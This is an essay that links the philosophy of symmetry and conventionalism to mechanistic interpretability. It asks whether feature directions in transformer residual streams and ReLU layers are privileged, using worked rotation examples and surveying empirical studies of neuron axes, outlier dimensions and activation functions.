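Philosophers agree less on why the inference works. Dasgupta argues that nobody could detect a quantity that varies under the symmetries, and that we should do without undetectable structure. Read and Møller-Nielsen, in *Redundant Epistemic Symmetries*, worry that accounts of this kind make the notion of symmetry itself unnecessary. *The Epiphenomena Argument for Symmetry-to-Reality Inference* instead justifies the inference by arguing that variant quantities don't affect how the invariant ones evolve. Earman (2023), in *Evaluating the Symmetry to Reality Inference*, denies that every symmetry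 is a sign of redundancy. Møller-Nielsen (2016), in *Invariance, Interpretation, and Motivation*, thinks that a symmetry only gives us a motive to look for a clear account of what symmetry-related descriptions have in common, and that until we have one, we aren't entitled to say they describe the same reality. We have such an account for absolute velocity, a theory of space-time in which acceleration is well defined but absolute velocity isn't.

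Nobody can measure a Newtonian particle's absolute velocity, but anyone with a model's weights can run it and print the coordinates of an activation vector. Those coordinates can't be detected by someone who sees only the outputs. So the first premise has to be about what the network computes, not about everything that is true of the stored numbers.

Whether feature directions are conventional depends on how much of the computation a symmetry must preserve. In *A new perspective on objectivity and conventionalism* (Nounou, Dorato and colleagues, 2010), a symposium on Debs and Redhead's book, Sebastian Lutz and Stephan Hartmann object that invariance is always relative to a structure somebody chose beforehand, because the structure determines which transformations are allowed. If we require only that the outputs stay the same, then two networks that reach the same outputs by completely different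 internal steps count as equivalent, and there are no facts about internal steps. Features would then be conventional, but so would every other claim about how a network works. A conventionalist who wants to single out feature directions has to use a narrower group of transformations, such as the rotations, which preserve a great deal of the computation.

### Rotating everything together

The second premise is true under the conditions given in the previous section. One condition is that all the matrices that touch the stream turn together, which *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, also stresses. If one of them can't turn, the symmetry is gone. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) uses this exception by rotating the stream between layers while keeping the model's final matrix frozen. The other weights then can't simply absorb the rotation, because the frozen matrix can't turn with them.

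The third premise is also true. If a feature lies along one coordinate axis, a random rotation spreads it over all d coordinates, and each typically gets about 1/√d of its size. In the model that Elhage and colleagues rotated in their study of privileged bases, d was 1,280, so each coordinate would get about 3%.

The trouble lies in the step from these premises to the conclusion. Take the French direction (0.6, 0.8) and the dog direction (0.8, −0.6), and suppose that a neuron reads the stream with the weights (2, 1). Now rotate the whole network with the matrix Q from the first section, which turns (a, b) into (0.6a + 0.8b, −0.8a + 0.6b). A French text about a dog has strength 5 along both directions:

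| | Original network | Rotated network |
|---|---|---|
| French direction | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) |
| Dog direction | (0.8, −0.6) | (0, −1) |
| Activation vector for the text | (7, 1) | (5, −5) |
| Weights with which the neuron reads | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Weights · French direction | 2 | 2 |
| Weights · dog direction | 1 | 1 |
| Input to the neuron | 15 | 15 |
| The same, after deleting the French direction | 5 | 5 |
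| The same, after setting the first coordinate to zero | 1 | 5 |

Every list of coordinates in the first four rows has changed. The dot products have not, and this holds for any reading weights r, any direction d and any rotation Q:

$$(Qr)\cdot(Qd)=r^{\top}Q^{\top}Q\,d=r\cdot d$$

In both networks, the neuron responds twice as strongly to the French direction as to the dog direction, and deleting the French direction lowers the neuron's input by 10. Only the last row differs, because the first coordinate is a different direction in each network. So "the first coordinate carries French" is true of only one network, as in the third premise, while "the neuron reads the French direction with weight 2" is true of both.

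Jacobs (2021), in *Invariance or equivalence*, finds the same gap in arguments about physics. Concluding that a quantity is unreal because two models of the same facts disagree on it requires a further assumption, which Jacobs calls the *Value-Magnitude Link*, that a given value must represent the same thing in every model. Suppose one model places particle A at position 1 and particle B at position 2, and a second model shifts both by one, so that A is at 2 and B is at 3. If both models describe the same situation, position 2 stands for B's place in the first model and A's place in the second. Someone who believes places are real can accept this and conclude that the labels have moved.

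The same happens in the table, where (0.6, 0.8) denotes the French direction in the original network but a different direction in the rotated one. The neuron reads this second direction with weight 0.4, and its counterpart in the original network is (−0.28, 0.96). The argument from symmetry fails because it requires a list of numbers to denote the same direction in every equivalent network. The list of coordinates is conventional, but this doesn't yet show that the direction is.

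We can identify a direction in the residual stream across equivalent networks without using its coordinates, by which components write along it, how strongly other components read it, and the angles it makes with other directions. This resembles a view of space, described by Møller-Nielsen, on which points are real but are nothing more than nodes in a network of geometrical relations. Elhage and colleagues, in their 2021 article on transformer circuits, multiply the matrix with which one layer writes by the matrix with which a later layer reads, and call the result the *virtual weights* between the two layers. If an earlier neuron writes along the French direction, its virtual weight to the neuron in the table is 2 in either network. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* likewise proposes a reference frame based on the model's own prediction, which rotates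 with the network because it is not tied to particular coordinates.

The toy models of superposition are a direct counterexample to the argument from symmetry. The network compresses a list of features x into the shorter vector h = Wx and then reconstructs them as

$$x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b)$$

Every rotation Q of the compressed space is an exact symmetry, because (QW)ᵀ(QW) = WᵀW and so replacing W with QW doesn't change the network's output. But the network both writes and reads feature i along column i of W, so the feature directions rotate with W. If five features form a pentagon, the whole pentagon rotates, and a direction halfway between two corners stays halfway between them rather than becoming a feature direction.

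The symmetries of a linear channel without normalization can change angles, so fewer facts about directions hold in every basis. The neuron reads French with weight 2 whichever basis we choose, but whether French and dog are perpendicular depends on the basis.

Work on real models mostly treats the coordinates as disposable but keeps the directions. *Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs* (2024) saves storage by rotating a model to standard axes computed from its weights. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026) reports on a small transformer that learns to classify from examples in its prompt. Forcing it to ignore arbitrary labels for the input and output dimensions made its weights more structured, and it still responded to prompts much as the unconstrained version did. This is evidence that the weights contain structure that doesn't come from the arbitrary choices.

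*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares separately trained transformers and proposes that they compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream, which can be learned from one batch of activations. An SAE readout or a *steering vector*, a direction that researchers add to the stream to change a model's behaviour, transfers from one model to another to the extent that it lies along directions the rotation leaves fixed. If the models share input and output weights, those weights fix some directions. One would expect this if each model had its own coordinates but the directions had counterparts in other models. But the largest model named in the title has only 70 million parameters, so the hypothesis may not hold for larger ones.

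### Another decomposition of the same network

The conventionalist has a better argument, which doesn't use symmetry. Even with the network's weights and activation vectors unchanged, if one set of directions decomposes those vectors into features, a rotated set decomposes them equally well, so calling either set "the features" is a choice.

The algebra looks like that of the linear channel. Put the feature directions into the columns of a matrix D and the strengths into a vector f, so that h = Df. Then for any invertible matrix R,

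$$h=Df=(DR^{-1})(Rf)$$

In the linear channel, the two factors were weight matrices, and changing them produced a different network. Here D and f are part of the investigator's description, and changing them leaves h the same.

For instance, we could replace the French and dog directions with two other perpendicular directions, (0.99, 0.14) for French plus dog and (−0.14, 0.99) for French minus dog.

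| Text | Activation vector | Strengths: French, dog | Strengths: sum, difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, no dog | (3, 4) | 5, 0 | 3.54, 3.54 |
| Dog, not French | (4, −3) | 0, 5 | 3.54, −3.54 |
| French, with a dog | (7, 1) | 5, 5 | 7.07, 0 |

Both pairs of directions rebuild every activation vector exactly. Both also give the same result for the neuron with weights (2, 1), whose weights become 2.12 on the sum direction and 0.71 on the difference direction. For the last text, the result is 2.12 × 7.07 = 15, as before.

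Philosophers call a theory *underdetermined* if the evidence fits a rival theory equally well. Here the rivals are two decompositions of the same vectors, whereas the argument from symmetry concerned one decomposition written in two coordinate systems. A French text that doesn't mention a dog activates a single feature in one decomposition and two in the other. Statisticians have long known this problem from factor analysis, where rotated hidden factors can fit the data just as well. Whether the two decompositions really conflict or differ only verbally is a question about conceptual relativity.

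Lutz and Hartmann give the example of a student's office furniture. One can describe it as a chair and a desk, the chair lighter than the desk, or as a collection of legs, surfaces and backs, some of which belong to the chair and some to the desk. Moving the furniture or renaming its parts will not turn the first description into the second. Somebody has to decide what counts as an object, and Lutz and Hartmann consider that choice conventional unless there is a further argument for one of the descriptions.

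The argument from decomposition doesn't need a symmetry, so it also applies where rotations change the network's behaviour. In a ReLU layer, the symmetries identify the neuron axes, but Bricken and colleagues looked for features of their 512 neurons along other directions because they expected the neurons to mix several features. Showing that a basis is special therefore doesn't show that its axes are the features. Conversely, a layer with full rotational freedom may still have a best decomposition, as the toy models do.

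*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) comes closest to endorsing the argument from decomposition. It disputes the assumption that a network has a "One True Decomposition". Researchers often see a problem when a larger dictionary splits one feature into several narrower ones, but this is a problem only if there is a single correct set of features. The paper recommends *explanatory pluralism*, the use of several overlapping models for different purposes, and would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This position is weaker than conventionalism, because a pluralist can still say that the French direction is better than the sum direction for suppressing French output, since deleting the sum direction would also disturb texts about dogs.

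### Why readability doesn't choose

An obvious answer to the conventionalist is that a probe can read "this text is in French" from the activations with a single direction, so French must be one of the features. The conventionalist's best reply is that the same is true of far too many other properties. In the example, the dot product with (0.99, 0.14) gives the combined amount of French and dog, exactly and for every text. More generally, if there are d independent feature directions in a d-dimensional space, then every weighted sum of their strengths has an exact linear readout. For the weights c, it is

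$$c\cdot f=(D^{-\top}c)\cdot h$$

There are infinitely many choices of c, and all the resulting readouts work on new texts if the readouts of the original features do. Testing a probe on new texts still rules out accidental fits. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier with a bias can reproduce any yes-or-no labels for 4,097 vectors in general position, even labels chosen by coin toss. A classifier fitted to coin tosses fails on new texts, while the probe for French plus dog still works.

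Definitions of a feature that rely on readability have the same problem. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that interpretability researchers call features: individual neurons, linear directions, dictionary elements and components of circuits. A linear direction qualifies if its dot product with the model's activations varies systematically with "some property of interest". The investigator chooses that property, so someone interested in French finds a direction for French, and someone interested in the sum finds a direction for the sum.

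The reply is correct, but it only rules out readability as a reason to prefer one decomposition. There could still be other reasons, such as how the network uses the directions. Suppose that many neurons respond only to French and many others only to dog. Each neuron then needs one connection if the features are French and dog, but two if the features are their sum and difference. If each neuron instead responded only to the sum or only to the difference, the sum and difference would need fewer connections. The network's weights determine which case holds, not the investigator's choice.

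The statistics of the strengths could also determine which directions to use. Suppose that French and dog each occur independently in 1% of texts, always with strength 5. Of 10,000 texts, about 99 are in French but not about dogs, 99 are about dogs but not in French, and one is both. Describing them takes 200 nonzero strengths with the French and dog directions, but 397 with the sum and difference. The strengths of French and dog are also independent, while those of the sum and difference are equal in size whenever only one property is present.

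A conventionalist could ask why fewer connections or fewer nonzero strengths should indicate what the network represents, rather than just which description is shorter. Elhage and colleagues could answer this for their toy models because they had generated the data from sparse features themselves, and they called those features the "ground truth". Nobody has a list of the true features for a language model, so the same answer isn't available there.

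## In what senses can a basis be privileged?

In their 2022 article on toy models, Elhage and colleagues gave the residual stream as an example of a space without a privileged basis. A year later, Elhage and colleagues found that the residual stream of a trained model did have one. These claims are compatible because the 2022 article used "privileged" to describe the operations that a network performs, while the 2023 study used it to describe the values that its activations take. Researchers also use the word for directions that their own method has picked out. Each sense has its own test, and the same directions can pass one test and fail another.

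### Three tests

A basis is *architecturally privileged* if no symmetry of the network turns it into a different basis. The neuron axes of a ReLU layer are privileged in this sense because the layer's only symmetries are permutations and positive rescalings, which map the set of axes onto itself. The stored coordinates of the residual stream are not, because rotating the stream together with all the matrices that read from or write to it leaves the network's output unchanged.

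Whether a basis counts as privileged can depend on how much rewriting of the network one allows. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* lists the gains in normalization layers among the things that cannot absorb a rotation. But one can multiply these gains into the next matrix before rotating. This doesn't change what the network computes, so it seems fair to allow it here.

Architecturally privileged directions don't have to be the stored axes, or even form a basis. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) designed activation functions that apply tanh along chosen directions. One network had 48 such directions in a layer of 24 neurons.

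A basis is *statistically privileged* if a trained network's activations behave differently along its directions than along others. To test the stored axes, one can randomly rotate the activation vectors, without changing the network, and see whether a statistic such as coordinate kurtosis changes. A change would not show what is special about the axes. De Varda and colleagues distinguish two possibilities, that the same axes recur in independently trained systems and that the axes line up with properties people can name. To test for recurrence, they compared models with other language models and with brain scans of people reading the same sentences. A random rotation lowered the average correlation between model coordinates and small regions of the brain from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. The second test, unlike the first, requires the researcher to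 choose properties, and they used grammatical correctness, category membership, and ratings of words for sensory and emotional qualities. The stored axes again did slightly better than random ones, by between 0.018 and 0.054.

Directions other than the stored axes can be statistically privileged too. For example, if a layer's activation vectors vary five times as much along (0.6, 0.8) as along the perpendicular direction, (0.6, 0.8) stands out in the data. Whether the data can single out a complete set of directions in this way depends on how far the data depart from a Gaussian distribution.

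A direction is *analyst-relative* if it comes from a method, dataset or purpose that the investigator chose. The test is whether the direction changes when the investigator makes another reasonable choice.

### Directions that pass only one test

Imagine a ReLU layer with a few hundred neurons and many thousands of features, each of which feeds into the layer along a random direction. The numbers going into a neuron then have much the same distribution as the dot products with any direction drawn at random, so nothing in these statistics gives the neuron axes away. They are still architecturally privileged, since the ReLU acts on them and on no other directions. (After the ReLU, the axes are easy to find, because no coordinate is negative and a rotation would produce negative ones. Bird avoided this trivial effect by studying layers with no activation function immediately before them.)

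Real neurons are rarely such a pure case. Elhage and colleagues call a representation *partially basis-aligned* if each feature direction involves only a few neurons, which is compatible with superposition. Gurnee and colleagues found evidence for something like this in an MLP layer that they believed to be in superposition. They could detect compound words, such as "social security", better from the 50 most useful neurons than from the 50 most useful directions of a random basis. So neurons' axes can be somewhat special statistically as well as architecturally, even where individual neurons don't correspond to features.

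A basis can also be statistically privileged without being architecturally privileged, as the stored axes of the residual stream were in the model that Elhage and colleagues rotated. A few coordinates, called outlier dimensions, took extreme values, which pushed the coordinate kurtosis far above 3. The rotation brought the kurtosis down to almost exactly 3 and left the model's function practically unchanged.

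The rotation spreads an outlier thinly over all the coordinates, but the activation vector still takes the same extreme value along some direction. The direction with extreme values is a stored axis only in the original network.

Separating these senses can also resolve an apparent disagreement between theory and measurement about the residual stream. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), a mathematical account of when networks that solve the same hard task must come to resemble each other, locates privileged axes in a transformer's attention and MLP branches but not in the coordinates of the residual stream, where the branches are added together. De Varda and colleagues found that the stream's coordinates recur across models a little more than random ones do. The two results are compatible if the theory describes what the architecture imposes and the measurement picks up something that training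 adds.

For an analyst-relative direction, take the most common recipe, the *difference of means*. One averages the activation vectors of texts that have a property, does the same for texts that lack it, and subtracts. In the running example, a French text adds (3, 4) to the activation vector and a mention of a dog adds (4, −3). If no text in the dataset mentions a dog, the difference between French and other texts is (3, 4), which is exactly the French direction. If half of the French texts mention a dog and none of the others do, the difference is

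$$(3,4)+\tfrac12\,(4,-3)=(5,\,2.5)$$

This is about 27 degrees away from the French direction, although the network is the same. An analyst-relative direction can still be well defined and useful, since the recipe and the dataset determine it completely, and adding it to the stream may well make the model write French. But anyone who reports it has to say which dataset it came from.

### Where the optimizer belongs

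The outliers are hard to classify. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the Adam optimizer causes them, but don't claim to have proved it. Adam adjusts each stored number separately, so it treats the stored axes as special, but it is not part of the finished network.

The symmetry test shows the difference if one applies it to the training step instead of the network. Suppose a neuron writes to a two-dimensional stream with two weights, whose gradient is (3, 4). On its first step, Adam divides each entry by its own size, so it changes both weights by the same amount, (1, 1) in units of the step size and ignoring the sign. Now rotate the network with the matrix Q from the earlier examples. The gradient becomes (5, 0), and Adam's step is (1, 0). If Adam respected the symmetry, its step would instead be the rotated version of the original one:

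$$Q\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.4\\-0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

Plain gradient descent passes this test because it steps along (3, 4) in one network and along (5, 0) in the other, which is the same direction in rotated coordinates. With Adam, two networks that compute the same function can start to compute different functions as soon as training continues.

The measurements by de Varda and colleagues fit a cause that acts during training. They compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in random seed, at 29 stages of training and five model sizes. Before training, the stored axes matched across the two models only 0.003 better on average than rotated axes, a difference not distinguishable from zero. By the end, the advantage was 0.014, and most of the growth came late. They suggest, but have not tested, that a coordinate of the stream may receive most of its input from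 a few MLP neurons and take on their response patterns, possibly because Adam scales each weight separately. If so, the axes that the architecture privileges in the MLP would make the stream's axes statistically distinguishable too.

The kind of privilege a basis has is distinct from what caused the privilege. The Adam optimizer is a possible cause, and the resulting privilege in the trained network is statistical. Calling it architectural would wrongly imply that the network needs its stored axes to perform its computation.

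### Directions that the network uses differently

Two papers from 2026 apply the word "privileged" to directions that have nothing to do with stored axes. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked inside Anthropic's Claude models for the concepts that a model is in a position to put into words. Their instrument, the *Jacobian lens*, measures how a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t affects the stream at the final layer, at the same token or a later one. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects. They average it over tokens and over a thousand prompts:

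$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

Multiplying J_ℓ by the final matrix U, which turns the stream into token scores, gives UJ_ℓ. Each row of this product is a direction v for one token. The dot product of v with the current activation vector estimates how strongly the activation disposes the model, in an average context, to produce that token now or later. Averaging over contexts separates a general tendency to produce "spider" from whatever the model is doing with spiders in one prompt.

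There are more tokens than dimensions, so these directions can reproduce an activation vector in many ways. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as the set of linear combinations, with positive coefficients, of a few of these directions, usually at most 25. The J-space part of the activations is small, never accounting for more than 10% of their variance beyond what random directions would explain.

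They built a vector for each concept, as with a difference of means, by recording the stream after a request to talk about the concept and subtracting the average for a hundred others. Typically only 6–7% of the variance of such a vector lay in the J-space. To see what this small part does, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They then swapped the chosen item for another, using either the part of the vector inside the J-space or the part outside it, scaled to the same size. The new item entered the model's top five answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the inside part and in 5% when they swapped the outside part.

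These directions control only part of what the model does with a concept. When the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" as the model processed a Spanish passage, it identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author in that language. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Anyone looking for a language's direction therefore has to specify whether they mean the one the model uses to write about the language or whatever it uses to write in it.

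None of the three tests captures what is special here. The J-space has little of the variance, so its importance doesn't come from its size in the data. Nor does it depend on the stored coordinates. If one rotates the whole network by Q, the Jacobian becomes QJ_ℓQᵀ and the final matrix becomes UQᵀ, so

$$(UQ^{\top})(QJ_\ell Q^{\top})=(UJ_\ell)\,Q^{\top}$$

Each direction v becomes Qv, and its dot product with the rotated activation vector stays the same. The privilege is *functional*, meaning that the trained weights treat these directions differently from others. In the middle layers, the next MLP layer amplifies them up to about ten times as much as random directions. The researchers also found a small group of attention heads that copy them from token to token. To test whether any other set of directions with the same angles between them would have done as well, they rotated only the directions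 and left the weights alone. No comparably distinctive group of heads existed for the rotated set. This control differs from the rotation in the symmetry argument, which also rotates the weights.

The J-space partly reflects the investigators' choices. Each of its directions corresponds to a single token, although many concepts take several tokens to express, and the investigators call the limit on the number of directions "somewhat arbitrary". In some layers, the MLP amplifies certain SAE directions more strongly than J-space directions, which they take as a sign that the lens only approximates the structure they are looking for.

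### Geometry around the predicted token

Guda's *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* treats the meaning of "privileged" as an open question and proposes that a privileged geometry should at least be statistically distinct from the rest of the stream. Its candidate is the *prediction direction*, the row of the final matrix for the token the model is about to predict. This direction changes from one token to the next, so it is a moving reference point and not a basis.

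The method removes the component along this direction from each activation vector and ranks the remaining directions by how much the activations vary along them across prompts. In ten models, Guda then scrambled the few directions of greatest variation by rotating the activations within them at every step of generation. This changed the first token of the answer in 64% of cases, and often the kind of answer, for instance from continuing a story to commenting on the request. Scrambling the next group of directions changed the first token in only 28% of cases and mostly altered later content.

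It is unclear how much of this structure depends on the prediction direction. Guda points out that this direction is 84 to 87 degrees from the directions of greatest variation, but almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in a space of thousands of dimensions. The scrambled groups also differ in variance, so the earlier change may partly reflect a larger disturbance. Better evidence comes from comparing the method with an ordinary ranking by variance, which doesn't remove the prediction direction first. One pattern Guda measured, the tendency of activation vectors to bunch together more in the high-variance directions, was weaker in the ordinary ranking, at about 80% of its strength on the simplest prompts and 46% on the most varied. But Guda acknowledges not trying the direction of the runner-up token, or a random one, in place of the prediction direction. Without those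 tests, the structure may be real but not organized by the prediction, and the choice of anchor still depends on the analyst.

Guda's post also misdescribes the earlier work. Guda explains that rotating the stream and the weights together should leave the function the same, then objects that "that's not the way trained models work", citing the 2023 study of privileged bases. In that study, Elhage and colleagues found that the rotation changed the model's loss by less than a different random seed would have, and concluded that the model "is genuinely rotation-invariant".

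### What the conventionalist has to deny

The symmetry argument holds that feature directions are a convention because the network can be rotated. It assumes that there is no architectural privilege, which is true for the residual stream but not for a ReLU layer. The argument is compatible with outliers lying along stored axes, since there is an equivalent network in which they don't. But to show that directions are conventional, and not just coordinates, it must also rule out statistically or functionally privileged directions. The symmetry gives no reason to do so, because rotation preserves both the extreme values along an outlier direction and the effects of the J-space.

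A conventionalist who argues from decomposition, on the grounds that different sets of directions rebuild the same activation vectors equally well, can accept architectural privilege, because features in superposition needn't follow the neuron axes anyway. But the conventionalist has to deny that statistical or functional privilege settles which directions are the features. Outliers are easy to answer, because a coordinate can take huge values without representing any property of the input. The J-space is harder to dismiss, because swapping one part of a concept vector changes the model's answer and swapping the rest hardly does. The conventionalist can still reply that this favours a region of activation space over its surroundings, and that the list of directions within the region depends on the vocabulary and on a limit the researchers chose.

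Explanatory pluralism, the milder view that different purposes call for different decompositions, is compatible with all three senses. The Spanish passage supports it, since the directions that work for changing what the model says about a language don't work for changing the language it writes in.

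## Do activation functions align features with neurons?

The neuron axes of a ReLU layer are architecturally privileged even if no feature lies along any of them. Training will tend to align features with these axes only if doing so lowers the network's error or some other quantity that training minimizes.

### The advantage of a separate neuron

Suppose that French and dog are each either absent or present with strength 5, and that a layer has two neurons. If each feature has its own neuron, both strengths pass through the ReLU unchanged and the next layer can read either one. Now suppose that the neurons instead receive the sum and the difference of the two features, as in the conventionalist's alternative decomposition:

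| Text | Into the neurons: sum, difference | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| French, no dog | 3.54, 3.54 | 3.54, 3.54 |
| Dog, not French | 3.54, −3.54 | 3.54, 0 |
| French, with a dog | 7.07, 0 | 7.07, 0 |

To recover the strength of French, the next layer has to combine the two outputs with fixed weights. The dog text must give 0, so the first weight must be 0. But then the French text with a dog also gives 0, when it should give 5. A bias doesn't help, because the text with neither property must give 0 too. Before the ReLU, weights of 0.71 and 0.71 would have worked for all four texts.

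A separate neuron can also filter out noise. With a bias of −1, a French neuron removes any French strength below 1, whatever else the text is about. On the sum neuron, the same bias removes a stray French strength of 0.8 only if there is no dog. If there is a dog, the neuron is already well above its threshold, so the noise passes through.

There are two ways to mix the properties without losing information to the ReLU. One is to add a bias of 3.54 to the difference neuron so that its value never falls below zero, but the neuron is then active even on texts with neither property. The other is to add a third neuron that receives the difference with its sign flipped.

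### When mixing costs more activity

*Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) proves a theorem about the first of these costs. It aims to explain why single neurons in the brain often respond to only one thing, such as the animal's location. The model has independent factors eₖ, each with mean 0, variance σ² and values between −a and a. The neurons' responses are z = Me + b, where M holds the mixing weights and b the biases. The cost to minimize is the average squared activity. No response may be negative, and the total variance of the responses is fixed at C, because otherwise the cost would be lowest if every neuron stayed silent.

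Consider a neuron that computes 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂. Since the factors are independent, they sometimes reach opposite extremes together, and the weighted sum then falls to −1.4a. The neuron therefore needs a bias of 1.4a to stay non-negative. A neuron that responds to e₁ alone, with weight 1, has the same variance but needs a bias of only a. With the smallest biases that work, the total cost is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert z\rVert^2=\Big(1+\frac{a^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)C+a^2\sum_j\sum_{k\neq l}|M_{jk}||M_{jl}|$$

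The first term is fixed. The second is zero only if no neuron gives weight to two factors, so the sum is lowest exactly when each neuron leaves the factors unmixed. For two factors spread evenly between −1 and 1, the sum is 4.59 for two neurons that mix them in the proportions 0.8 and 0.6, and 2.67 for two unmixed neurons.

A second theorem extends this conclusion to a network that receives only mixtures of the factors and must reconstruct those mixtures from its neurons. The theorem assumes that the mixing directions are perpendicular and equally long, and that the overall size of the readout weights is fixed.

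The published version of this second theorem was wrong because it allowed the neurons to respond to the factors in any way. The corrected version includes a counterexample in which four neurons compute ReLU(u), ReLU(v), ReLU(−u) and ReLU(−v), where u and v are two mixed directions. The next layer can recover everything because ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u, and likewise for v. This is the extra-neuron rescue applied to both directions. Each neuron responds to both factors, yet the code's activity cost is 2/3, half that of the best unmixed code of the kind the theorem covers. This cost is the average of u² + v², which stays the same however u and v are rotated. With neurons paired in this way, the activity cost therefore doesn't favor aligned directions over mixed ones.

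The corrected theorem assumes that the responses are a linear function of the factors, so it covers only neurons whose input to the ReLU is never negative. For other networks, Whittington and colleagues rely on simulations. A network with one linear hidden layer separated six factors when they required non-negative activity and penalized both activity and large weights, but dropping any one of these constraints left the neurons mixed. Under the same constraints, networks with five ReLU layers separated the factors in every layer when the inputs were linear mixtures of the factors, but only in the later layers when the inputs were nonlinear.

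The theorem is hard to apply to language models. Their standard training doesn't penalize activity, and a neuron's value in a gated MLP layer can be negative. The theorem also assumes at least as many neurons as factors.

### Too many features for the neurons

When there are more features than neurons, superposition works against the incentive to align features with neurons. Both effects can occur in a simple code. A layer of 512 neurons contains 130,816 pairs of neurons. Suppose that each feature switches on its own pair, setting both neurons to 1. The next layer can detect a feature by computing ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1), which is 1 if both neurons are on and 0 if only one is. It gives a false alarm when two other features switch on one neuron each, which is rare if features are seldom active. No neuron in this code stands for a single feature, but the axes are not arbitrary, because each feature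 involves only two of them and a random rotation would spread it over all 512.

Elhage and colleagues call such a code partially basis-aligned. They report that both clean and mixed neurons occur in practice. Many neurons in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 detect a single recognizable thing, such as a curve, but clean neurons seem rare in large language models.

### Neurons against random directions

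Researchers disagreed about whether neurons were special well before anyone used the term "privileged basis" for neural networks. A common way to interpret a neuron was to collect the images that activate it most strongly and look for what they share. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) questioned this method by applying it to random directions, collecting the images whose activation vectors had the largest dot products with each direction. They used AlexNet, a well-known classifier of photographs, and networks trained on handwritten digits. The images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a neuron. One random direction, for example, picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. The paper concluded that "the natural basis is not better than a random basis" for inspecting a layer.

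Their evidence was visual inspection, without a score. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced it with a count. They assembled images in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit of a layer, they set a threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of image positions, and marked the regions M where it does. They then compared M with the region L that shows a given concept:

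$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|M\cap L|}{|M\cup L|}$$

The sums in this ratio cover the whole dataset. A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the ratio exceeds 0.04, a lenient threshold. A layer's score is the number of different concepts that have a detector.

Bau and colleagues applied this to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, in a version trained to recognize places such as kitchens and coasts. After a random rotation of the activations, the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. A partial rotation reduced the number less. The rotation preserved all the information in the activations. The original detectors still existed as directions, but those directions were no longer axes.

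The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests measure different properties of a direction. In the French-and-dog example, the texts that score highest along the sum direction are all French texts about dogs, so anyone inspecting them would find a clear common theme. But the sum direction is a poor detector of French, because any threshold low enough to catch French texts without dogs also catches texts about dogs in other languages. Looking at the top examples can't reveal this, whereas Bau's ratio penalizes both false alarms and misses. However, the ratio gives no credit to a unit that tracks something nobody labelled. The 80% drop therefore shows only that neuron axes match a list of human concepts better than random directions do. This is good evidence against treating neurons as random directions, but it doesn't identify the activation function as the cause.

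### Moving the preferred directions

One can test the cause by changing the activation function and seeing whether the activations follow. Bird did this in the 2025 study by applying tanh along chosen directions instead of the stored axes. The networks were small autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input from the activations of a middle layer. Bird trained them on handwritten digits and small photographs, using gradient descent with momentum and no normalization, so that only the activation function would favour particular directions.

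Bird takes two of the chosen directions, sweeps a unit vector around the plane they span, and at each angle counts the activation vectors within a cone around it. In the main experiment, the cone extends about 26 degrees to either side of the unit vector. If activations cluster around the chosen directions, the count rises and falls regularly as the cone passes them.

Before training, the counts were very low throughout. After training, they peaked at the chosen directions. For some pairs of directions, the count rose and fell by about 90% of the dataset, while for others it hardly changed. Bird repeated the sweep with random directions and with the stored axes in a layer with 10 neurons and 20 chosen directions, and neither produced a regular rise and fall. In these networks, the activations aligned with the directions chosen for the activation function rather than with the stored axes.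 This is the clearest causal evidence available that activation functions align activations, although it comes from very small networks.

Activations can cluster away from the favoured directions. When the chosen directions formed a simplex, the generalization of a triangle's corners to more dimensions, the activations consistently clustered on the side opposite those directions. Clustering also doesn't show that each direction represents one property. Bird found some suggestive cases. One direction in a photograph network had strongly negative values for ships and aeroplanes and positive values for frogs and horses, which might reflect the presence of sky or water as opposed to woodland. But Bird picked these cases by hand, calls the interpretations subjective, and notes that other directions showed no such pattern.

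Bird's 2026 paper makes the opposite intervention by using isotropic activation functions, which act only on the length of the activation vector and so favour no direction. Bird factors a weight matrix as W = RΛQᵀ, where Λ is diagonal and R and Q are rotations. The weights of the neighbouring layers can absorb R and Q, leaving only the diagonal matrix Λ. Deleting a connection whose entry in Λ is close to zero has little effect.

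The axes from this procedure come from a particular way of factoring the weights, not from the activation function. For investigators who want interpretable axes, Bird suggests another choice, based on the statistics of the activations. An isotropic layer can therefore have useful axes, but its activation function does not favor features that lie along the axes in which the computer stores the activations.

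### Do separately trained networks share axes?

If activation functions favour certain axes, networks that start from different random weights might end up with similar neurons. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) found that the axes matter but that networks do not all converge on the same ones.

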